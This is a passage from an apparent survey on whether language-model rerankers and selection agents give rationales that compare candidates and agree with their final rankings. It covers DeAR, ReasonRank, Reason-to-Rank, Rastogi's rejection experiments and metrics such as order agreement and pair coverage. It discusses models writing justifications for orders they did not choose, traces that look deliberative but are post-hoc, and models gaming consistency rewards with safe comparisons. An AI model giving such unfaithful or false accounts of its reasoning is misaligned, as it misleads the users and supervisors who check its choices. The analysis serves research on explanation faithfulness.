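A model can also write a rationale for an order that it didn't choose. In *DeAR*, Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage reranker. The first stage scores each passage alone, and the second reads the best passages together and orders them. To train the second stage, they had GPT-4o write 20,000 examples of reasoning. The prompt in their appendix gives GPT-4o a query, the passages and a "predefined reranked output". GPT-4o has to list the information needed to answer the query, match passages to each requirement, and rank the passages by relevance, clarity and diversity, with scores that justify the given order.

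The main text of the same paper describes GPT-4o as producing the order and the reasoning together, but according to the appendix, the order came first. If the appendix is right, the reasons could not have contributed to the order.

GPT-4o would then have had to defend the order whether it was good or bad. The comparisons in its reasoning would probably agree with the order, but that would show only that GPT-4o had followed the instruction. A reader could also reconstruct the order from the scores, as with the published scores in the news example, but GPT-4o would have chosen the scores to fit it. The smaller model trained on these examples writes its reasoning before its order, so its traces would look like deliberation even though it had learned to write them from justifications.

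This prompt encourages some comparison. Several passages may match the same requirement, and judging how much diversity a passage adds requires looking at the others. Knowing the order also makes it easier to explain the gap between first and second place. But GPT-4o could satisfy most of the instructions by linking each passage to a requirement and scoring it, without explaining why one passage ranked above another.

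### What the training rewards

The usual measure of a ranking is *normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG. Each relevant passage adds to the score, but adds less the further down the list it is:

$$\text{NDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $rel_i$ is the relevance of the passage in position i, and Z is the same sum for the best possible order. The score therefore depends only on the order of the passages, and a perfect top ten scores 1, which papers often write as 100.

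Liu and colleagues use NDCG as the main part of ReasonRank's reward:

$$R = \text{NDCG@10} + 0.2\,\text{Recall@10} + 0.1\,\text{RBO}$$

*Recall@10* is the share of the relevant passages that reach the top ten. *RBO*, or rank-biased overlap, measures how similar the model's ranking is to DeepSeek-R1's. It compares the top one, two, three and so on of the two lists, giving more weight to the highest positions. The model receives this reward only if its output has the right format. A badly formatted ranking earns 0, and an output without the markers around the trace and the answer earns −1.

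REARANK's reward is similar, with 80% depending on how much the model improves NDCG@10, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If the initial order scores 0.3 and the best possible order scores 0.9, an order that scores 0.6 earns half of this part. The remaining 20% is for format. Some of it rewards including both a trace and an answer, and the rest rewards formatting the ranking correctly.

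Training also affects the trace, even though the reward does not depend on the trace's content. Both systems use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model answers the same query several times (8 for ReasonRank and 32 for REARANK). Each answer receives an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of every token in the above-average answers and lowers it for every token in the below-average ones, whether the token belongs to the trace or the order.

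A model may write in its trace that passage 3 is more useful than passage 7, then rank 7 above 3. If 7 is the relevant passage, the answer gets the same reward as if the trace had supported the order, and training makes the false claim more likely along with the good ranking. If the model correctly writes that 7 is more useful but ranks 3 higher, training may make the true claim less likely. Over many examples, GRPO could still favour traces that agree with the order, but only if the trace influences the ranking.

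The examples these models imitate aren't directly checked for agreement either. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1's orders against separate relevance labels and discarded examples with an NDCG@10 below 0.4, which tests the order but not the trace. Liu and Li selected Rank-K's traces by NDCG@10 and length. Abdallah and colleagues describe no reward for agreement in DeAR, and Reason-to-Rank doesn't have one, though other rerankers may.

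A developer could add a reward for rationales that agree with the ranking, for example by having a program extract every claim that one passage is better than another and check it against the order. But the model could earn this reward by making only a few safe comparisons, or by choosing an order first and then writing a rationale to fit it. The reward would therefore make the rationales more consistent with the rankings, but not necessarily more faithful to how the model produced them.

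### Candidates that never meet

ReasonRank and REARANK rank 100 passages with the moving window from *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, again 20 passages wide and moving in steps of ten. The first window covers positions 81 to 100, the second 71 to 90, and the last 1 to 20. After each window except the last, the ten highest-ranked passages move on to the next window and the other ten stay where they are. One final order therefore takes (100 − 20)/10 + 1 = 9 windows and produces nine traces. (Zhang and colleagues count ten because they use an approximation.)

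We can work out how many pairs the model ever sees together. Each window contains 190 pairs. Two consecutive windows share ten passages, which make 45 pairs, and a passage left behind never returns. The number of different pairs is therefore

$$9 \times 190 - 8 \times 45 = 1{,}350$$

out of 4,950. The other 3,600 pairs, or 73%, never share a window. The model never compares them directly, so its traces have no direct comparison to report.

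Some passages share a window with many more candidates than others do. A passage that starts in the top ten appears only in the last window, with 19 others, while one that climbs from last place to first shares a window with all 99. The final top ten always share the last window, so a single trace could explain their order. It is harder to explain to a user why one passage finished fifth and another forty-fifth if the two never shared a window. The explanation then has to go through other passages, for example by saying that the model ranked A above B in one window and B above C in an earlier one. That argument fails if the model would rank C above A, and models' comparisons do sometimes contradict one another in this way.

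The window also explains the recall term in ReasonRank's reward. Suppose a window contains two relevant passages. Ranking them first and eleventh gives an NDCG@10 of 0.61, but the eleventh passage does not move on to the next window. Ranking them ninth and tenth gives an NDCG@10 of only 0.36, but both passages move on. Adding recall at a weight of 0.2 narrows the gap, though the first ranking still receives about 0.71 and the second about 0.56, before the small RBO term.

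So in every window except the last, the model is partly selecting passages, as the complaints agent selects complaints, and the most informative comparisons would be between passages just above and just below the cut. A user who saw only the last trace would miss all of these comparisons. Models that can read all 100 passages at once avoid this problem, and Liu and colleagues plan to try that approach with ReasonRank.

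### Reason-to-Rank: asking for both kinds of reason

In Reason-to-Rank, which first appeared in 2024, Ji and colleagues prompt GPT-4 to give a comparative reason for every document. They start with the top 100 documents from a keyword search and have GPT-4 consider each in turn. It first judges whether the document applies to the query, then looks for direct evidence. If there is none, it considers whether a good document at that rank could lack such evidence. It returns an order and, for each document, a direct reason and a "listwise" reason that compares the document with others. They also prompt it to identify the parts of the text that influenced the decision.

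Ji and colleagues tested the effect of the reasons by varying which kinds they requested. The table gives GPT-4's results. DL19 and DL20 are sets of 43 and 54 web-search questions, Covid contains questions about COVID-19 research, and Robust04 involves searching older news articles. Ji and colleagues label all the scores NDCG@5, which counts only the top five documents.

| Reasons requested | DL19 | DL20 | Covid | Robust04 | Cost per query |
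|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 70.6 | 85.5 | 57.6 | not given |
| Direct | 75.3 | 69.9 | 83.3 | 52.9 | $0.134 |
| Comparison | 76.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 56.5 | $0.158 |
| Both | 77.7 | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.6 | $0.194 |

GPT-4 did better with comparison reasons than with direct reasons on all four sets, and better still with both. It is less clear whether it did better with reasons than without them. The "None" scores for DL19 and DL20 match, after rounding, the NDCG@10 scores of 75.59 and 70.56 that Abdallah and colleagues report for GPT-4. In that test, GPT-4 had an easier starting point because it reranked 30 passages that GPT-3.5 had already sorted. If Ji and colleagues took their baseline from the same source, the 2.1-point gain on DL19 does not come from a like-for-like comparison.

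Other results are mixed too. With both kinds of reason, GPT-4 scored slightly below its baseline on three of the six sets other than DL19 and DL20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash gained only 0.1 and 0.3 points on DL19 from giving both, and either kind alone lowered their scores. The significance marks don't help much, because several are next to scores below the baseline. Longer answers could also explain part of any gain. Ji and colleagues mention preliminary tests in which both kinds of reason helped even at a fixed length, but they had not yet run a controlled experiment.

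GPT-4 used an average of 4,650 tokens per query when asked for both kinds of reason, about 45% more than when asked for direct reasons alone. For 100 documents, that would be about 46 tokens each, which seems too few for a document's text and two reasons. These counts may therefore be for smaller groups of documents, in which case GPT-4 could not have compared every document with every other.

Ji and colleagues then used *distillation*, which means training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. The smaller model, or *student*, was Llama 3.1 8B. It learned to give each document a score and write the reasons, by minimising a weighted sum of three errors:

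$$\mathcal{L} = 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$ adds max(0, 1 − ($s_i$ − $s_j$)) for each pair in which document i should rank above document j. It reaches zero once i's score is at least one point higher.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}}$ measures how far the student's scores for the whole list differ from the target scores, after converting both into probabilities.
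- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ measures how poorly the student predicts the words of GPT-4's reasons.

None of these terms compares the reasons with the scores. If GPT-4's reasons fit its order and the student copies both well, the student's reasons will fit its own order. But if the student copies the reasons well and the order badly, no term penalises the contradiction itself. The listed training context of 1,024 tokens also fits only a handful of documents and their reasons, so many pairs of documents probably never appeared together.

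For the student, too, the benefit of each kind of reason varied with the questions. On DL19, it scored 75.4 when it learned both kinds, 74.5 with only direct reasons, 74.1 with only comparison reasons and at most 73.8 with none. On DL20, it scored 72.4 with both and 72.3 with only comparison reasons, but did worse with only direct reasons than with none.

Ji and colleagues evaluated the student's reasons by measuring how closely their wording matched GPT-4's. They used BLEU, which counts shared short sequences of words, and ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps. On DL19, the student scored 21.4 on BLEU and 36.8 on ROUGE-L, compared with 18.0 and 32.5 for a student trained without the two ranking terms.

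These scores show that learning to rank made the student's wording more like GPT-4's, but they don't measure whether its comparisons were right. If GPT-4 writes "Document 1 gives more detail than Document 2" and the student writes "Document 2 gives more detail than Document 1", six of the eight words match in order. The student's sentence then has a ROUGE-L score of 75, about twice the student's average on DL19, even though it makes the opposite claim. Comparing the student's claims with its own ranking would have caught a contradiction like this one, but Ji and colleagues did not do that.

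Later systems rank better than Reason-to-Rank on some of the same tests. Abdallah and colleagues report NDCG@5 scores of 76.9 to 78.4 on DL19 for versions of DeAR that also use Llama 3.1 8B in the second stage. Comparative reasons may explain little of this improvement, because DeAR's first stage already reached 75.9 to 78.2 by scoring each passage alone, without writing reasons. The prompts printed for ReasonRank, REARANK and DeAR do not ask for a separate comparative reason for each document, so a rationale may or may not mention competing documents.

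## How often rationales mention rivals

The mention rate is a simple first check on whether rationales compare candidates. It is the share of rationales that name or clearly refer to at least one rival, and it depends on what counts as a reference and what counts as one rationale.

### What counts as a mention

Suppose the complaints agent is explaining why it chose B. The table gives five sentences that it could write.

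| Sentence | Reference to rivals | What the supervisor would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| B has full documentation. | None | B's file |
| B is better documented than C. | Names C | The files of B and C |
| B is better documented than the other complaints. | Refers to all four rivals but names none | All five files |
| B has the strongest documentation. | Comparative word only | All five files, if "strongest" is literal |
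| B is a stronger case. | Comparative word only | Unclear, because there is no stated rival |

The second and third sentences count towards the mention rate, but the last two do not. A careful count would report each kind of mention separately, because some are much more useful to the supervisor than others. Naming C gives them a specific comparison to check, and may reveal which complaint came close to winning. The phrase "the other complaints" covers more rivals, but it would fit any winner on any list. A model could reach a mention rate of 100% by adding "compared with the other candidates" to every paragraph.

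Taken literally, "the strongest documentation" means the same as the third sentence, but writers also use superlatives for emphasis. If the agent says that both B and D have "the strongest documentation", it is probably not comparing them with anything.

Naming a rival doesn't guarantee a comparison either. "B and C involve the same retailer" mentions C but gives no reason to prefer B.

The unit of counting matters most for reasoning traces. The complaints agent writes one paragraph for each winner, so each paragraph is a rationale. A reranker may write a single trace about 20 passages, and it will name several of them there. If we count whole traces, the mention rate will be close to 100% whether or not the reranker compares the passages. It is more useful to measure what share of the remarks about individual passages refer to another passage.

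### Asking which candidate the model ruled out

The most direct figures come from a small pilot in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026). Rastogi gave three models the same 40 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from Wikipedia. Each question came with several candidates and a short profile of each. The models were probably the same three open models that Rastogi used in later experiments, which have seven or eight billion parameters.

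The pilot counted *contrastive rejections*, in which a model rejects a candidate by naming something its profile lacks. In an example from the later experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It chose one film and said it had ruled out another because the profile did not mention the director's death.

The models gave a contrastive rejection in 25 of 120 answers (20.8%) when the prompt didn't ask for one. When it asked which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked, they gave one in 87 of 120 (72.5%). In at least 62 cases, then, a model named a rival's fault only when asked.

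This suggests that models leave rivals out of their rationales partly because of what the prompt asks for. It doesn't show that the models compared the candidates when they chose. The request presupposes that the model ruled out a candidate because of a gap in the candidate's profile, and a model can give such an answer whether or not that happened. Some answers also named gaps that did not exist.

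Accuracy was 68.4% without the request and 68.2% with it, so the request doesn't seem to have made the models much better or worse at choosing. They may still have chosen different candidates each time, and with only 40 questions, the comparison could have missed a change of several percentage points.

The 20.8% is the share of answers counted as saying what a rival lacks. Other answers may have mentioned a rival without saying this, so the true mention rate was at least 20.8% and may have been considerably higher. The counting rules were not strict, though. In the later experiments, 15.7% of the rejections that passed the checks only ranked the rival below the chosen candidate.

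People may mention rivals more readily. Annotators in the study by Paranjape and colleagues contrasted the options in most of their explanations without being asked, but those questions had only two options, and the researchers counted contrasts differently.

The pilot's figures may also not apply to rerankers or to the strongest current models. The pilot tested a single choice among a few short profiles, where a missing fact is easy to point out. In a long ranking, two good passages often differ in degree. Rastogi's later experiments used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, not frontier models.

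### Which rival the model names

A model that mentions a rival can still choose an unhelpful one, such as the weakest complaint on the list. People may do something similar. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that someone answering a why-question may favour a foil for which they have a coherent explanation.

Rastogi's later experiments provide some evidence that models tend to name serious competitors. They measured the probability of the model choosing each option before any changes to the profiles. With four options, the rival the model said it had ruled out had an average probability of 0.145, compared with 0.075 for another option it had not mentioned. With six options, the averages were 0.140 and 0.060.

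Rastogi takes this as a sign that the model rejects the option it ranks second. The averages don't quite establish that, because they compare the named rival with only one other option. In choosing that option, the experiment favoured those that lacked the same fact as the named rival. The probabilities were also missing for some answers. Still, the models do not appear to have been naming weak rivals.

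The same experiments show that an automatic count can easily go wrong. Rastogi used a program to find the chosen option in each answer. In 17.1% of the answers with a verifiable choice, the program's first version returned an option that the model had just rejected. For example, when an answer opened with option E and then ruled out A, the program recorded A as the choice.

Another check looked for other candidates' full titles in sentences that Rastogi had added to the profiles. It missed references to them in 28.0% of one set of sentences and 4.3% of another, presumably because some sentences used only part of a title. References to numbered passages are easier to find than film titles, and references to job applicants would be harder, because a rationale might call a rival "she" or "the other engineer".

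### An earlier count of contrastive words

In an older study, *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024) reported a similar pattern. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain the output of an image classifier that labels street scenes. The language models received a table with the classifier's label, its probability, the importance of features such as cars and trees, and the less likely labels. For one image, the classifier gave "parking lot" a probability of 52% and "industrial area" 11%. The less likely labels are the rivals here, although the language models were explaining the classifier's decision rather than their own.

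Across 42 scenarios, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze observed that the models mostly failed to mention alternatives unless the user asked about them, and that GPT-3.5 was worse than GPT-4. In the parking-lot example, GPT-4's first reply gave the label, its probability and the importance of cars. It listed an industrial area, a motel and a petrol station only when the user asked what else the scene could be.

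The prompt may have encouraged this. It limited replies to 50 words and included a sample conversation in which the assistant mentioned another label only after the user asked what would happen without a sidewalk. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may simply have copied this pattern.

Tekkesinoglu and Kunze counted contrastive words and phrases, such as "different", "distinguish" and "compared to", but did not calculate a rate for their observation. They found that GPT-4 used a wider variety of these terms than GPT-3.5. We can't use this count to determine how often the models mentioned alternatives spontaneously, because it included replies to users who had asked how two scenes differed. The list also included "both" and "while", which appear in many sentences that contrast nothing. They also found that the quality of the contrasts varied considerably.

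### References to other passages in reasoning traces

The example traces in papers about rerankers show how a model mentions rivals when it ranks many candidates. The developers chose these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often rationales mention rivals.

Zhang and colleagues print parts of two REARANK traces for a question about why insects are attracted to light, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. In each part, the model remarks on five passages. None of the earlier remarks refers to another passage, even though the model describes passages 2 and 3 in identical words. In two of the later remarks, the model does refer to another passage, calling passage 2 the "same as" passage 1 and passage 4 the "same as" passage 3.

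Zhang and colleagues describe this as a concise way of comparing passages. It saves words and identifies duplicates, but if two passages are the same, the remark gives no reason to rank one above the other. The comparison between the two traces is also uncertain, because they seem to describe different sets of passages.

Liu and colleagues print six traces in which the seven-billion-parameter version of ReasonRank ranks 20 passages. For one query, a geometry problem about a triangle inside a circle, the model first remarks briefly on each passage. Only one remark, that passage 18 is similar to passage 14, refers to another passage. The mention rate is therefore 1 in 20 if we count each remark in this part of the trace as a rationale, and 1 in 1 if we count the whole trace as one rationale.

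In the printed text, the model then returns to the six most promising passages and again discusses them one at a time, although Liu and colleagues call this a detailed comparison. It describes passage 2 as very similar to the problem and passage 1 as possibly useful, so a reader can work out why 2 ranks above 1. The order of passages 12, 17 and 4 is much harder to work out, because the model describes each of them as possibly relevant.

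Other traces compare groups of passages. For a question about why hair turns grey, the model picks out eight passages that explain the biology. It puts seven others in a less direct group and four more in a group about hair care or demographics. This grouping explains why a passage about stem cells ranks above one about hair care. But when the model discusses one of the eight best passages, it never mentions any of the other seven. It ranks passage 4 first without explaining why that passage beats passage 5, which the model calls "key", or passage 8, which it calls "crucial".

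The clearest comparison is in a trace about a programming problem on finding the longest increasing path through a grid of numbers. The model ranks passage 2 first because it deals with increasing paths in a grid, while passages 19 and 8 deal with grid paths that need not increase. This reason for first place is contrastive because it includes what the rivals lack, but it doesn't explain why passage 19 ranks above passage 8.

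Some passages are ranked without any comment. In a trace about whether the Greenwich meridian has moved, there is no comment on passages 6, 13, 15 and 17 before the final ranking, yet three of them rank above passage 19, which does get one. Most users wouldn't need an explanation for positions this near the bottom of the list, but job applicants rejected by a model that skipped them in the same way would have good reason to object.

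The DeAR paper by Abdallah and colleagues is less informative on this point because it prints a training example without the reasoning. The example ranks three passages about the meaning of "shape" in art in the order 1, 2, 3. A reader can guess that the third passage comes last because it is mainly about three-dimensional form. The first two both define shape, and the order alone doesn't show why the first ranks higher.

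To estimate a mention rate for any of these rerankers, someone would have to split a random sample of traces into remarks, leaving out the final order because it names every passage. They would also have to check by hand whether words such as "similar" and "less relevant" refer to a particular rival.

### Whether readers can supply the missing rival

Leaving rivals out of a rationale may be harmless, because people often imply a contrast without stating it and their listeners still understand it. Besch and Gerstenberg describe a full contrastive explanation as having four parts: the fact (the agent chose B), the foil (it could have chosen C), a reason (B has full documentation) and a contrasting reason (C does not). A reader who knows the fact, the reason and one of the other two parts can usually infer the last part easily. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people explaining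 why an item belonged to a category implicitly drew on an alternative category without stating the contrast.

This reply is strongest when the reader knows the context well. In one of Besch and Gerstenberg's vignettes, Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works well and opening the window does not help much. Sally then opens the window. If someone asks why, readers can work out that the question is probably why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, but only because they have read about it. Besch and Gerstenberg also told participants to assume that the person asking knew as much about the situation as they did.

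The complaints agent's supervisor isn't in this position, because the supervisor has read nothing about the other three complaints. If the agent says it chose B because B was fully documented, the supervisor may reasonably infer that C wasn't. That inference is false if all five customers kept their receipts, even though everything the agent wrote is true.

Different readers may also want different comparisons. The customer who sent complaint C wants to know why the agent did not choose C, while the supervisor may be more interested in E.

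The experiment by Besch and Gerstenberg suggests that a short rationale for a selection should name the strongest candidate that was not selected, if people look for the foil in what could have happened instead. This is an extrapolation, because the participants were interpreting questions about everyday actions, not reading reasons for a ranking.

A model may have trouble guessing which comparison a user wants. Judgments about what could have happened instead explained 67% of the variation in people's choices of foil, but only 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's choices and 31% in Llama 3.1 70B's. Besch and Gerstenberg therefore suggest that people asking a chatbot a why-question may need to state the contrast themselves. The supervisor could ask why the agent chose D rather than C, instead of just why it chose D. Rastogi's pilot suggests that the agent would usually name something C lacks,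 but the supervisor would still need to open C's file to check.

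## Whether stated comparisons match the ranking and the texts

A reader can check a rationale's comparison of two candidates against the ranking, to see whether the model placed them in the stated order, and against the candidates' texts, to see whether they differ in the stated way. A comparison can match only one of these.

### Order agreement and pair coverage

Suppose the complaints agent receives a new batch of five complaints, A to E, and may again pursue two. It ranks them A, C, B, E, D, so it pursues A and C. Its rationale is: "A is a stronger case than B. C is also a stronger case than B, although B is better documented than C. D is a stronger case than E." We can check this rationale against the order in five steps:

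1. Take the order from the agent's final answer.
2. Split the rationale into separate comparisons, each with a winner and a loser. "A and C are stronger than B" would make two.
3. Sort them into *overall claims*, which say that one candidate is better on the whole, and *attribute claims*, which say that it is better in one respect.
4. Divide the number of overall claims that match the order by the total number of overall claims. This is the order agreement.
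5. Divide the number of pairs that the rationale compares by the number of relevant pairs. This is the pair coverage.

A model may reverse a comparison partway through a reasoning trace, so it makes sense to count only the last overall claim about each pair in a trace.

| Comparison | Kind of claim | Does it match the order A, C, B, E, D? |
|---|---|---|
| A is stronger than B | Overall | Yes |
| C is stronger than B | Overall | Yes |
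| D is stronger than E | Overall | No, E is fourth and D is fifth |
| B is better documented than C | Attribute | The order can't settle this |

Order agreement is therefore 2 out of 3. The five candidates make ten pairs, and the rationale compares three of them. The supervisor mainly wants to know why some complaints won and others lost. Two winners and three losers make six winner-loser pairs, and the rationale compares only two of these, A against B and C against B.

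Either number can be misleading without the other. If the agent had written only that A is stronger than D, its order agreement would be 100%, even though it had compared only the best complaint with the worst and left out every close case.

A random order of the five complaints would also match at least two of the three claims half the time. A single short rationale is therefore little evidence of how well a model's claims fit its rankings, and a useful estimate would pool the claims from many decisions.

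### The last winner and the first loser

The most important comparison is between C, the lowest-ranked complaint the agent pursues, and B, the highest-ranked one it does not. Swapping these two is the smallest change to the order that would alter the selection. Swapping A and C, or B and E, would leave the selection the same. If the supervisor accepts the rest of the order, a good reason for placing C above B also justifies the whole selection, because A ranks above C, and E and D rank below B.

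The false claim about D and E doesn't affect the selection, since both complaints lost, but it may still be a sign that the agent used different judgments for the rationale and the order. Order agreement is therefore worth reporting twice, once for all claims (2 out of 3 here) and once for those that compare a winner with a loser (2 out of 2).

If the agent added that B is stronger than both E and D, the supervisor could infer the other four comparisons between winners and losers, provided the agent's judgments are consistent.

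### Attribute claims and their weight

The claim that B is better documented than C seems to favour B, yet the agent ranked C higher. This isn't a contradiction, because C may be better in another respect that counts for more. Suppose B scores 0.9 for documentation and 0.4 for the size of the loss, while C scores 0.5 and 0.7. If documentation has weight w and the loss has the remaining weight, the totals are

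$$B = 0.9w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 + 0.5w$$

$$C = 0.5w + 0.7(1-w) = 0.7 - 0.2w$$

C has the higher total whenever w is below 3/7, or about 43%. If the agent also wrote that documentation counted for half of the decision, the totals would be 0.65 for B and 0.60 for C, and the rationale would contradict the order. A rule such as "documentation comes first, and the size of the loss only breaks ties" could also contradict the order, but writing only that documentation "mattered" would not.

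Counting this attribute claim as a mismatch would lower order agreement to 2 out of 4 and penalise the agent for one of its most helpful remarks. From B's acknowledged advantage, the supervisor can infer that C must have had something to outweigh it. A model could then improve its score by omitting every advantage of the losing candidates.

### Claims that only restate the order

A rationale can also have perfect order agreement without explaining anything. A simple program could read the order A, C, B, E, D and write ten sentences, one for each pair, starting with "A is stronger than C" and "A is stronger than B". Order agreement and pair coverage would both be 100%, but the supervisor would learn nothing beyond the order itself.

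Rastogi asked models what a rejected candidate's profile lacked, but in 15.7% of the 1,264 items in the experiments, or about 200 rejections, the model only ranked the candidate below its choice and gave no missing fact to check. The share could be higher when a prompt doesn't ask for a missing fact, but Rastogi did not test this.

A system can also guarantee that the reasons agree with the decision by giving the decision to the model that writes the reasons. *DeAR*'s training prompt seems to have done this with rankings, and *TRACE* (2025) does it with reliability scores for statements. In *TRACE*, one model scores a statement, and a second model receives the score and writes bullet points to justify it. To test whether the justification fits the score, *TRACE* changed the score before passing it on, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, and measured whether the justification shifted accordingly.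 A shift would show that the justification follows the score, but also that the second model will justify a score the first never gave.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested whether models' reasons go beyond restating their verdicts. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged pairs of answers in which one was correct and the other contained a deliberate error, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. When a judge chose correctly, another model checked whether its rationale identified the error or a relevant criterion, or just repeated the verdict.

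On a set of difficult pairs, the share of correct verdicts with a substantive rationale ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (95% interval 11–78%) to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (75–100%). These figures probably rest on very few cases, since the percentages and intervals are what we would expect from 4 out of 9 rationales and 11 out of 12. The model that checked the rationales may also have been too strict. On 120 rationales that one human annotator also judged, it rejected 12.8% of those the annotator accepted and accepted none that the annotator rejected.

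The measure also excludes wrong verdicts, which makes weak judges look better. GPT-4o-mini gave a substantive rationale for 75.0% of the correct verdicts checked, but Li and colleagues estimate that it gave both a correct verdict and a supporting rationale for only 20.3% of the difficult pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two figures were 85.7% and 76.9%.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons

Other researchers study the same problem in *generative reward models*, judges that write out their reasons and help train other models with their preferences. *R-Align* (2026) calls it "spurious correctness" when such a judge picks the right answer but gives unsound reasons. It points out that the usual training checks only the final preference, much as rerankers' training rewards only the order.

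One remedy is to reward reasons that resemble a person's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) splits the model's rationale into single reasons, matches them with reasons that a person gave, and multiplies two rewards:

$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The rationale reward is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose a person gave two reasons and the model gives three, of which the first and third match the person's. At the first match, one of the one reason listed so far is right, and at the second, two of three are. The reward is the average of these fractions, (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. If the matches came second and third, it would be (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.58. This reward is multiplied by the reward for the verdict, so a right verdict with poor reasons gets a low total reward.

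This method needs a set of human reasons, and it gives no credit for a sound reason that the person didn't think of. *Judging the Justification* (2026) avoids this by directly assessing whether a rationale is valid and whether it supports the verdict. If a model reaches the same correct verdict several times with different rationales, its method trains the model to prefer the better-justified ones. This is close to a reward for order agreement, but it applies to single preferences, and it doesn't guarantee faithful reasons either.

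### Checking comparisons against the candidates' texts

The supervisor has to open both files to check the claim that B is better documented than C. The files may support the claim, contradict it, or be inconclusive.

Rastogi's experiments provide the clearest measurement of such errors. Every profile was in the prompt, so the models needed only to read a short text correctly to avoid them. In about 32% of specific rejections, the models claimed that a profile lacked something it contained. The rate was almost the same whether they volunteered the rejection (31.6%) or were prompted for it (31.8%).

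A check of order agreement would miss these errors, because the model's reason for rejecting the rival fits its choice even when the reason is false. A model that invents a difference between two equally qualified job applicants makes the same kind of mistake.

Asking for comparisons also seems to produce more true claims and more false ones. Models in Rastogi's pilot gave contrastive rejections much more often when the prompt asked for them. If about 32% of these rejections were false with or without the request, the share of answers with a true rejection would rise from about 14% to 49%, and the share with a false one from about 7% to 23%. The supervisor would get more reasons for the ranking but would need to check each one just as carefully.

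There are several reasons to treat the 32% with caution. The models were small, and the pilot contained only 25 unprompted rejections, so the close match between the two rates could be luck. Rastogi also used text-matching rules to decide whether a profile contained a fact, and some were faulty. The rule for dates of death accepted the word "studied" followed by a year, because "studied" ends in "died". This affected only 0.9% of the date sentences Rastogi later checked. But another rule, which sorted the models' complaints by topic, matched "son" inside words such as "person" and "Johnson" and misclassified 112 of 127 complaints as being about parentage.

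A profile could also contain a fact of the relevant kind about a different person. If a model says that a film's profile doesn't mention the director's death, and the profile gives the date of an actor's death, a simple rule might wrongly count the model's claim as false. Human readers would have to check a sample to estimate how often this happens.

A true claim about a rival may not explain the choice, so a full check must also confirm that the chosen candidate has what the rival lacks. The rival may still be the better candidate despite lacking it. In 18.8% of the items that Rastogi attempted, the model had ruled out the correct answer.

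### Comparisons in product advice

Recommendation systems face the same problem when they show a customer several products. In *Comparative Explanations of Recommendations*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) aim for explanations that lead a user to the same ranking as the system. In their example, three hotels, A, B and C, are listed from best to worst. Suitable explanations make the reasons for that order easy to see. But if a more favourable explanation replaces C's, C sounds about as good as A, and the reader may lose trust in all three recommendations.

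The system writes about one hotel at a time. It takes a sentence from the hotel's reviews and rewrites it to reflect how the hotel's score compares with those of places the user has already reviewed. All the explanations use the same reference places, so a reader can compare the hotels with each other. If the explanations suggest that A is better than a familiar hotel and C is worse, the reader can infer that A is better than C.

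This goal suggests another test of rationales. We could give readers the rationales without the order, ask them to rank the candidates, and compare their rankings with the model's using Kendall's tau. Unlike order agreement, this would also work for pointwise rationales, which contain no comparisons to count. A high tau would not show that the rationales are faithful, though. Yang and colleagues' system needs only the recommender's scores, so its explanations can lead a reader to the recommender's order without revealing how the recommender arrived at it.

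In *This Suits You the Best*, Attri, Attri and colleagues (2025) had language models compare three products in a table and add a final verdict for the customer. Three raters scored 500 of these summaries from 1 to 5 on qualities including clarity and faithfulness. Each score covers a whole summary, so the scores don't show what share of the individual comparisons was true or matched the verdict.

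One of the printed tables, written by Qwen2-7B, shows why individual comparisons need checking. It compares three pairs of Adidas shoes and lists as a drawback of the second pair that it may be less durable than other options. A customer can use the table to check that the first pair costs 1,961 rupees and the third 1,959, but can't check the durability claim, because the table has no row for durability and the more durable options are unnamed.

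Comparisons are harder to verify when the relevant facts are not in the prompt. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, checked whether recommended cars met customers' explicit requirements for the drivetrain or transmission. Out of 3,129 answers, they confirmed that 356 recommendations met these requirements and 34 did not. Most of the remaining 2,739 could not be settled, often because the model had not specified the exact version of the car. Checking a claim that one car suits the customer better than another would require such facts about both cars.

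The same researchers also tested whether models stand by their recommendations. Six models each recommended a car, then compared it with another that people had suggested online for the same request. The models did not know which car was their own choice, and they saw each pair in both orders. They preferred the other car in both orders in only 1.9–6.5% of the comparisons. This is similar to measuring order agreement for a single pair, except that the models compared the cars after making the recommendation, and the other car may not have been a candidate when they made it.

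A model's comparisons can still be unreliable when its rate of reversals is low. Llama-8B had the lowest rate, 1.9%, but in 25.6% of comparisons it chose the first-listed car in both presentations. It preferred its own recommendation both times in only 59.1% of comparisons, while the other five models did so in 78.5–85.8%. If Llama-8B wrote that one car was better than the other, the claim might depend on which car the prompt listed first. Hallak and colleagues left the models' original explanations out of these comparisons and did not check whether those explanations were true.

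### The lack of measurements for full rankings

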